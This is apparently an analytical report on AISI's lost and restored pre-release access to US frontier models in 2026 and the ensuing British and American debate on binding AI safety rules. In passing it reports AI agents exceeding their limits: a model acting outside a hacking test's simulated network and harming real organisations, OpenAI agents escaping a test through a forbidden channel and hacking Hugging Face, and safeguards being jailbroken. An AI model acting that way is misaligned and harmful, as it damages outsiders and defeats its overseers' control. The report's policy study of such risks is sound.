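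About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. Early reports treated it as the company's own decision, and ITPro mentioned fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The British government did not complain publicly. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

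Anthropic did give METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to the model and its written reasoning for ten business days before the release (METR, 2026). METR assessed how well the model could carry out AI research. It ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. The evaluation was useful but did not replace AISI's usual tests of hacking and safeguards.

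Those tests would have been particularly valuable for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model had the strongest hacking abilities of any the company had released. Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. But in June Amazon's researchers had got past the previous version's safeguards after both Anthropic and AISI had spent time attacking them, which suggests that each extra team of skilled testers is worth having.

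AISI's staff could still use Fable 5.1 from launch day, like any other customer. But when the public version refused a task, they could not tell whether the underlying model was capable of it, and Anthropic could fix any weakness they found only after the launch.

### The request and the American reasons for it

Donald Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations in New York on 22 September, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico published its report on 24 September. Its sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

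A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This confirmation is important because the White House did not reply to either outlet, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

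*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the three models released on 22 September and called Opus 5.5 the second model that Anthropic had declined to submit that month. Neither company confirmed this. AISI probably did not test the three models before release, but the evidence for this is weaker than for Mythos 5.1.

The administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared new models with partners. Trump's June order had followed similar reasoning, since the first users of a new model get a head start on fixing software flaws.

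This is a good reason to let American agencies see a model early, but a poor reason to make AISI wait until after its release. Fable 5.1 went on sale to the public the same day that Mythos 5.1 reached its first approved users. A foreign criminal who got around Fable's safeguards would have had the same hacking abilities that ONCD was keeping from British officials. British and American organisations also run much of the same software, so AISI's reports of flaws would usually have helped both countries.

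Each additional group of testers adds some risk that a model will leak, but that risk is probably small. Testers who use a model on its developer's servers, as METR did, never hold its weights. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, the larger risk is theft from the companies themselves.

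The official also said the request was justified "because they're American companies". Britain had accepted part of this argument in the Bletchley statement on testing, which recognised a role for governments in evaluating models developed in their own countries. ONCD broke no agreement by asking companies to wait, but its request hindered the partnership between AISI and CAISI that the Trump administration had promised to develop in the Technology Prosperity Deal.

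### How long AISI went without access

Many accounts, including *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), say that the episode lasted 17 days. This is the time between Politico's report of 24 September and the Telegraph's report on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind. The figure therefore covers only the time the restriction was public, and AISI was without access for longer.

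British testers' loss of access to Anthropic's models began no later than 1 September and probably in August. METR's ten business days must have started by about 18 August, so Anthropic had a version of the model it was willing to show outsiders by then. AISI normally tests at the same stage.

The date of ONCD's request is not public. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House acted in September and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. These statements are unlikely to both be true, because Anthropic released the model on 1 September. ONCD may have made the request in August, or Anthropic may have withheld the model before there was a general request, perhaps because it had promised in June to give the US government earlier access to its models.

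AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release on 3 September, but it is unclear whether testing began before the launch. Astra was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and the company rated its cybersecurity capability as "critical", so it was the kind of model that ONCD would have wanted American agencies to see first. If AISI lost early access to any OpenAI models, they were probably those released on 22 September.

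It is also uncertain when the restriction ended. The White House must have changed its mind between 25 September, when the British official confirmed the request, and 11 October. The restriction on Anthropic's models therefore lasted at least 24 days and perhaps as long as eight weeks.

The reversal allowed developers to share their models but did not oblige them to. The clearest evidence that AISI regained access in practice is that it tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release. The model was out by 11 November, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the document that Anthropic published with it. AISI included its test results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 2 December. It had been unable to do this kind of work on Mythos 5.1.

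### Was it already American policy?

The administration official told Politico that waiting for American review had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's earlier tests make it hard to believe that this was the policy before the summer of 2026.

| Model | Release | AISI test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | Yes, together with the American institute |
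| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | Yes, together with the American institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026, to selected organisations | No |
| OpenAI Astra | 3 September 2026 | Unclear; AISI tested it in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Probably not |
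| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | By 11 November 2026 | Yes |

The tests of Mythos Preview and Fable 5, both conducted under Trump, are better evidence than the two tests of 2024, which a Trump official might fairly leave out because they took place under Joe Biden.

These tests do not quite disprove the official's claim, because American agencies might have finished their own reviews before AISI began. That seems unlikely for Fable 5. Anthropic launched its less restricted version, Mythos 5, "in collaboration with the US government", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Yet three days later, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw both models because of a report from Amazon. If American agencies had already reviewed the models thoroughly, they would presumably have known how well the safeguards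 worked and objected before the launch.

The administration also had no settled procedure for such reviews by 4 August, three days after the deadline in Trump's June order. Officials were still meeting technology companies to finalise one, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The process was to cover only closed models, which their developers tightly control. It was unclear whether the White House would publish the details or how it would enforce the process.

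The official may have been describing a practice that developed over the summer. In June the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the government had restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations before foreign ones. Americans got access first in both cases. Axios reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told staff at the time that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model". The officials who ran such an informal practice could easily have seen it as a policy, but AISI and the developers had no published rule to consult.

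### Why the White House changed its mind

The American government has given no public reason for the reversal. Reuters, in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), relied on the Telegraph's report and received no immediate answer from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. The only sourced explanation is the Telegraph's, which Butcher summarised. It credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI.

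Lobbying may well have worked. Keir Starmer's government had failed to win an exemption from the June ban on foreign users, but its autumn request was much easier to grant. The exemption would have covered a whole country, whereas the autumn request was only for one government body, which already worked with CAISI, to test models before their release. However, the account of Narayan's success makes the British government look good, and no American official has confirmed it.

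Another plausible explanation is that the request had achieved its purpose. According to Politico, ONCD wanted British testers to wait only until American agencies had finished, so officials may have felt able to relax the request once their own review process was running. American agencies might then still see each model first, and AISI would receive it afterwards but before the public. The reports of the reversal do not rule this out.

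The administration's attitude to safety also seemed to be changing. Companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord on 29 September. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters described the decision on British testing as part of a softer approach to international work on AI safety. That description fits the timing but doesn't explain why officials made this particular concession.

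Publicity may have contributed too. Before 24 September, outsiders could blame Anthropic for leaving AISI out. Politico's report shifted the blame to the White House and put pressure on British ministers to respond. The developers may also have asked for the change, since AISI's tests help them find weaknesses before their customers do. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but neither has direct evidence.

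It is unclear how many companies the decision covered. According to Butcher, the Telegraph reported renewed access to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Either ONCD's request covered more companies than Politico reported, or the Telegraph was listing the main developers that work with AISI.

Narayan did not become noticeably quieter about regulation, even if the White House had demanded British silence on it in return for access. Butcher reported that Narayan was preparing to say in a speech on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's story, that frontier companies must improve their security and could not regulate themselves.

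### The accident during AISI's own testing

AISI had given American officials one possible reason for caution that summer. On 4 August it published a report on a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the simulated network it was supposed to attack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was normal in its hacking tests at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

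AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests. The accident seems unlikely to have prompted ONCD's request, although it came to light about two weeks before the latest date on which METR could have started work on Mythos 5.1. The official who defended the request gave other reasons, and the request also covered OpenAI. An American agency worried about careless testing could also have asked AISI to change its methods, which AISI did anyway.

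When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests, presumably including AISI's. AISI's work had therefore probably helped to change Anthropic's view of its own models shortly before the company left AISI out of the next test. The working relationship between Anthropic and AISI evidently survived, since they published separate investigations of the accident on the same day, 23 October, less than two weeks after the reported reversal.

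### How far Britain can rely on voluntary access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI "can no longer take privileged access for granted". The autumn episode showed that the institute depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as developers. A private request from ONCD was apparently enough to interrupt the arrangement, without a law, a court or a public announcement.

AI companies release models often enough that a six-week gap in access can include several launches. Anthropic released major models on 1 September, on 22 September and again by 11 November, and OpenAI released its own on 3 and 22 September. If AISI lacks access before a launch, it can test the model only after the public has it, so access that is usually available is much less useful than reliable access.

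Those who are less worried can point out that the White House reversed the restriction within weeks, although no British law required American companies to cooperate and Britain had little obvious means of retaliating. Anthropic then let AISI test Mythos 5.2 early, even though it could have kept using METR and American agencies. On this view, AISI is secure because it is useful, and a White House that wanted good information about American models would have been foolish to exclude it for long. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and it has a much larger budget than CAISI, which uses AISI's testing software.

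This reply is persuasive about the companies, which receive expert testing from a government body that does not compete with them. Anthropic's behaviour after the reversal also suggests that it had not wanted to end the relationship. The reply is weaker about the White House. If Narayan's lobbying was decisive, AISI regained access through a political favour that a future president or cyber director could refuse to repeat. AISI was also as useful in August as in October, and this did not prevent the interruption.

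Both arguments can be right. AISI's value makes a permanent exclusion unlikely, but the lack of any legal protection makes further interruptions quite likely. To justify keeping a large testing institute, Britain would need assurance that it would not be shut out permanently, and after October 2026 it had reasonable grounds to believe that. It did not have reasonable grounds to expect the uninterrupted access it would need to plan its defences around the results.

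Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They propose that it help build a British industry of private firms that test AI systems, with AISI's Inspect software as a common standard. AISI could set requirements for firms that test systems used in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation service could certify the firms that met them. AISI would also do more research that does not require early access to American models, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think AISI's independence from both AI superpowers would make it a credible broker on such questions.

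These would be sensible uses of AISI's skills, though the first would need ministers to widen its remit, and both would compete for the time of a limited technical staff. They would make the institute less vulnerable to another request from ONCD, but the British government would still not know what an unreleased model can do, which is the information it lost in September. Legally requiring developers to submit their models would address that problem more directly, but a company could then face contradictory demands from London and Washington.

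## The argument over binding rules in London and Washington, autumn 2026

AISI regained early access to American models in October 2026 through a decision that the White House could reverse. On 18 November a committee of British MPs urged the government to fill gaps in the law on early access, accident reporting and the power to stop dangerous models. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law because he feared it would leave Britain without the models altogether. In the United States, Donald Trump obtained voluntary safety promises from leading developers, and Congress considered stronger bills but passed none. California, New York and Illinois went further than either national government.

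### The committee's case for a law

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members first questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with AISI and senior officials. Four weeks later they agreed their report, *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689). The chair, Liam Byrne, and six of the other ten members belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

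The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British policy:

- no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable
- no statutory powers to obtain models
- no independent check on developers' safety claims
- too little control over how companies train and contain models and use them internally
- no duty to produce evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
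- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- inadequate rules on liability and compensation
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee acknowledged that voluntary cooperation had made AISI's work possible. But this cooperation did not guarantee that testers would see a model before release, that a developer would disclose an incident, or that anyone would act if officials and the developer disagreed about the danger.

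Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 in September had just illustrated the problem of access. The company sold Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, to British customers from the first day, so if the law had made testing a condition of sale, Anthropic would have risked losing those sales by refusing to allow it.

The problem with incidents had become obvious in July, when several OpenAI agents got out of a test by communicating through a message board they were not supposed to use, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A reporting duty is probably the easiest of the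 committee's ideas to defend, because it puts little burden on developers and lets other companies guard against the same failure.

A power to halt a model is more contentious. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reported that two OpenAI tools needed only five hours to beat the hardest of AISI's hacking tests. AISI can warn the developer and the public about such a result, but the developer decides what to do next. Members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. An order under such powers could stop a company from serving British customers and switch off computers in Britain, but it would not directly affect a model running in an American data centre.

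No one can recall a model once its weights are public, so the committee treated irreversible releases as a separate gap. It was particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. Any safeguard for these models has to work before publication, when a British law would have little power over a Chinese company.

Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally. Byrne raised this with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November, warning that some companies were starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham replied by reading from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. AISI's staff wrote that they were highly uncertain but believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to the transcript in *Today's AI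 debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A law that applied only when a model went on sale would come too late to address this danger. British inspectors could visit Google DeepMind's laboratories in London, but they could hardly do the same at OpenAI's in San Francisco.

The government had made a start on liability in its budget of 28 October, when it promised to consult in 2027 on who should bear liability for cyber breaches. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, called this the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government, though it takes up one bullet point in a 166-page document. The pledge concerns insecure technology in general, so it may do little for people whom AI systems harm in other ways. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had already listed uncertain liability,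 a lack of transparency and a fragmented set of regulators among the problems. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, subjects that AISI mostly leaves to others.

Byrne's committee also made an economic case. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. The members argued that people and businesses would adopt AI widely only if they trusted it, and that recent accidents had damaged that trust. Their argument is plausible, but the estimates measure the benefits of using AI and do not show that a safety law would make British firms use more of it.

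The report's main weakness is its breadth. The committee thought Britain might need five approaches at once: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Labour's earlier bill lapsed after ministers enlarged it to cover copyright, and a bill meant to close ten gaps could easily lapse too. A general duty to prevent harm would also be hard to enforce until someone decided which harms are acceptable, the committee's first point. A short bill on access, incidents and the power to halt a model would address the failures that occurred in 2026.

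### AISI's place in government and the case for a separate regulator

The committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator. It wanted to protect AISI's voluntary cooperation with companies and its ability to attract talent, which is a good reason to give any new powers to a separate body. Engineers who show AISI a model with its protections removed, or talk frankly about a failed safeguard, would be more guarded if the same officials could fine their company or stop its launch. A separate regulator could order the tests and act on the results while AISI did the technical work.

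Separation would not fully solve the problem, because a regulator would want AISI's findings. Parliament would have to decide what AISI could pass on, and developers would have to trust AISI to keep to those limits. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that some officials feared a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American tools.

Responsibility for AI is already divided between departments. AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office since Burnham abolished its old department in July 2026, while Reynolds runs the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Onwurah addressed Narayan as a minister in both departments and congratulated him on a role that lets him attend Cabinet. The government announced new defences on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued jointly with AISI,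 the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital and culture. Byrne's committee formally oversees Reynolds's department, so its remit does not automatically extend to AISI's budget or management.

The arrangement has given AISI direct access to the prime minister, who received a letter from the institute and quoted it to MPs a day later. As a result, the minister who argued most publicly against a testing law does not run the institute that would do the testing. Narayan is the obvious person to reconcile the two positions.

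In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to MPs on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and greater use of frontier AI in the government's own cyber defences. Both measures depend on the companies, because the response team needs to hear about incidents quickly and the defenders need access to the best models. No British law on frontier AI requires developers to report incidents quickly.

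In her letter, Onwurah also questioned how close the government had become to those companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how ministers would stop ARIA's commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. AISI, a separate organisation, also depends on good relations with developers whose products it is meant to evaluate.

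### The clause on AI companies in the cyber bill

Ministers had meanwhile asked Parliament for some legal powers over AI developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. In his October statement, Narayan said he was considering how the bill could deal with emerging threats. The government tabled its own amendment a week later, on 19 October.

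Descriptions of the amendment differ widely. Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that it was meant to help the government learn how cyber incidents involving AI occur and stop them from happening again. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused.

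Both descriptions can be accurate, because a government can take a broad power for a narrow purpose. Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation, which they make under an act and which Parliament normally cannot amend. They promised to consult industry first. Until those rules existed, the clause would put few specific duties on developers, but a later government could use it more aggressively than this one intended.

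According to Smith, the clause would reach foreign developers through their customers. If an energy company or data centre in Britain relied on a model, the developer could count as a critical supplier and be covered by the bill. This is a sensible way to protect a power station, but a poor substitute for the testing law that Labour once promised. A new model has no customers before its release, so a power that depends on who uses the model might not have helped AISI obtain Mythos 5.1 in August.

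Smith also objected that the government had added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left only one day, 26 October, for real scrutiny. The complaint is fair, because ministers had yet to write the limits of the power. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The clause was probably still in the bill, since governments rarely lose their own amendments, but it was not yet law.

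The rest of the bill would require faster reporting of cyberattacks. Organisations it covers would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Some would also have to warn affected customers. These duties fall mainly on the organisation whose systems were breached. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a British data centre, the data centre would have to report the attack, but the agent's developer might have no duty to explain it. Ministers could use the new clause to create that duty.

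### Would a British law cost the country its access to new models?

Reynolds said on the BBC on 6 December that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and as a result "lost access to the frontier models", Constantin reported. He added that no country could pass such a law by itself, and that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He also thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive.

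He was right that Britain depends on foreign models. It has no developer that could replace the American companies, and British firms and public bodies use American models to find flaws in software before criminals do. A long wait for a new model could leave them less safe than using one that was imperfectly tested. The British market is also much smaller than the American one, so a company could more easily do without it.

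The best available figures only modestly support his fear. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, relative to the United States. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so such a law could not have caused Britain's 7%. The EU had an AI law, and its share was about four percentage points higher.

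These percentages combine short delays with outright refusals, so they could hide a few serious losses. They also do not separate the effect of the EU's AI law from that of its privacy and competition rules. They are an imperfect guide to what Byrne's committee wanted, because a duty to give officials every important model before release could be more burdensome than the EU's rules. Still, they suggest that most developers will accept a good deal of regulation to reach a large market, though it is less certain that they would do so for Britain alone.

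Reynolds also does not distinguish British customers' access to models after release from AISI's access for testing before release. A legal duty might persuade a developer to launch later in Britain, which would hurt customers, but it would give AISI a firmer claim to test any model that the developer did want to sell there. Without such a law, British customers had kept access to Fable 5.1 in September, but AISI had lost access to Mythos 5.1. During the June ban, Britain had lost both kinds of access because of an American order that no British law had provoked.

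His warning is strongest as an argument against a British power to veto new models. It is much weaker against the committee's proposals on incidents and whistleblowers, because the same companies already have such duties in California and still sell their models there. They would not leave the British market to avoid sharing an incident report they had already prepared for California.

The government's own amendment is hard to reconcile with the claim that Britain would have nobody to regulate. Seven weeks before Reynolds spoke, ministers had asked Parliament for powers over AI companies abroad, evidently believing they could use them. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It already does this for foreign cars and medicines, although no rival government is asking their makers to keep the products from British inspectors.

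The risk of American retaliation may be the stronger reason for caution. The White House had shown in June and September that it could interrupt British access, and it objects to foreign rules that fall mainly on American companies. If Reynolds was worried about retaliation, a narrow law that Washington had agreed to in advance would be safer than one that surprised it. But he spoke as if any legal step would be equally dangerous.

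Reynolds was also more cautious than others in the British state. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called a few days earlier for testing before release to become the norm. On 30 November Burnham had told MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts should be able to check how they managed risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Reynolds did not reject either aim, but if nobody can require independent checks, the developer still decides whether they take place.

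### The White House Accord

Trump's position changed quickly in September. On 14 September he wrote on social media that the idea of AI "taking over the World" was "a HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 29 September he and leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. An executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to use the term, but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The Accord covers the models that companies sell now, although its name suggests an agreement only about machines far cleverer than people.

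On 9 October the president's AI task force demanded that developers report security incidents involving their models. Officials described this as an obligation, but Congress had passed no law to enforce it. After the government shut down Anthropic's best models in June, a company would probably hesitate to ignore the demand. But reporting was also risky, because a report from Amazon had set off the June ban. A developer that expects an incident report to lead to its model's sudden withdrawal has a reason to define "incident" narrowly.

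Deadlines were added to the Accord in December. According to Reuters, the White House said on the 3rd that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

The companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may have to start work without an agreed test for a company to pass. Auditors also depend on the companies they audit for future business. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under detailed accounting rules and can lose their licences. Without comparable rules, an AI auditor could approve a company's paperwork and learn little about its models.

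Still, the Accord was a large change from the previous year, when Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". A company that has promised the president an outside audit will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical. The promised audits would also provide part of what Byrne's committee found missing in Britain, an independent check on developers' safety claims. But if the British government relied on them, it would have to accept auditors whom American companies had chosen to satisfy the president.

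### The bills in Congress

In September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had gone public with their fears, several bipartisan proposals for binding rules gained attention in Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They argued in a letter that incidents involving groups of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger, and that industry-led evaluations were "not enough". Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted to require a switch that would let a person shut down an AI system.

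By early December three broader proposals had become the main ones. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in how much they would demand of developers:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards.
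- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

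The SAFE AI Act's evaluators resemble the independent experts that Burnham suggested placing in the laboratories, and its liability rule addresses another gap the British committee identified. Labour's original plan would only have required laboratories to submit models for officials to see. Schiff's bill would go further by requiring approval, so officials could refuse a model's release.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a retreat from 2025, when Congress argued largely about removing state rules. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that after Politico published the draft in October, Anthropic said the wording on state law was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

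Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It shows how wide the range of opinion had become, but it was less likely to pass than the others.

Even the moderate bills were unlikely to pass. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had warned in September against smothering American innovation. Solender pointed out that Congress tends to overcome such divisions after a crisis, as it did after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Bills also lapse if they have not passed by the end of a Congress, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters would almost certainly have to start again in a Congress with new members.

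### What the states require

California passed the first of the three main state laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a group of researchers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained the law's reasoning. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait, and SB 53 is meant to produce evidence to help them choose. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose those practices and gives officials ways to check their claims.

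California's law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage serious risks, and to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Its success will depend on decisions California was still working out a year later, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones. If officials accept vague frameworks, a company could comply without changing its practices.

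New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the Californian model and add to it. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

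The table sets out what a large frontier developer must do, or has promised to do, as of early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Safety plans and incident reports | Outside checks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No duties specific to frontier AI | AISI tests models before release when developers agree | Voluntary; a clause in the cyber bill would give ministers powers over some developers |
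| US federal government | Six companies promised internal safety teams by 31 December; the task force demands reports of security incidents | The same six promised outside auditors by 31 December; federal agencies test models when developers agree | Promises and official demands, without a statute |
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No annual independent audit | In force since January 2026 |
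| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual independent audit | From 1 January 2027; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |

All three states impose stricter legal requirements on developers than Britain does. If a frontier model caused a critical safety incident in January 2027, its developer could have to report it to New York within three days and to California within 15. No law on frontier AI would require the developer to report it to the British government, even if some of the damage were in Britain. California also specifically protects employees who warn the authorities about a dangerous model, a protection that Byrne's committee found inadequate in Britain.

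Britain benefits somewhat from these laws without passing any of its own. Anyone in London can read a safety framework that a company has published to comply with California law, and AISI can compare it with how the company's models behave in tests. Incident reports are less useful to Britain because they go to state officials, who have no duty to forward them. American audits could also help if the auditors publish enough detail.

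The states are less able than AISI to check what companies tell them, because none can match its technical staff or its years of experience with unreleased models. California can require a developer to describe its safeguards, but AISI can test those safeguards itself and often finds ways to break them. Ziosi and the other researchers thought California needed more evaluators and better information about serious incidents. A government with both California's law and AISI would be much better informed than either government is now.

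### Are the two national governments converging?

In autumn 2026 the British and American governments moved towards the same measures. Burnham wanted developers to report incidents rapidly and let independent experts check their work. Trump's task force demanded reports of security incidents, and his Accord committed companies to using outside auditors. The American position had changed more, because a year earlier the government had argued that most such measures would hold back innovation, while Britain had supported independent testing all along.

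The two governments also set similar limits on regulation. Reynolds opposed a legal duty to test models before release, and Trump had ruled out a compulsory licence in his June order. But Byrne's committee and the sponsors of the main American bills all favoured government powers to examine models and stop dangerous ones. On that question, they were closer to each other than to their own governments.

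There is little sign that either government copied the other. Burnham told MPs that his principles came from AISI, from conversations with other leaders and from the companies, some of which had become worried that development was accelerating without guardrails. He borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump, but the companies could plausibly have been the starting point for both governments, because the same few developers were talking to both and had suffered the same embarrassing incidents.

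The two governments still differ over who should do the checking. Britain relies on a public institute that developers do not pay, while the Accord relies mainly on auditors whom the companies hire. Washington can also put more pressure on American companies to keep their voluntary promises, because they have seen how export controls can hurt a competitor. Britain has no comparable threat. If Parliament passes the clause in the cyber bill, ministers will gain a statutory power over some foreign developers, but its value will depend on rules they have yet to write and on their willingness to enforce them against American companies.

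## The British plan for a G20 agreement and the American objection

By December 2026 the British government planned to seek an international agreement on AI before passing a dedicated law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain's main opportunity is the G20 presidency, which it takes over from the United States at a summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during 2027. In September the United States had asked the same members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. Burnham's proposals do not directly contradict that request, because he has so far proposed principles and technical standards without a new body. But he also wants independent experts to check developers' work, and the White House showed in the autumn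 that it wanted a say in when foreign experts saw American models.

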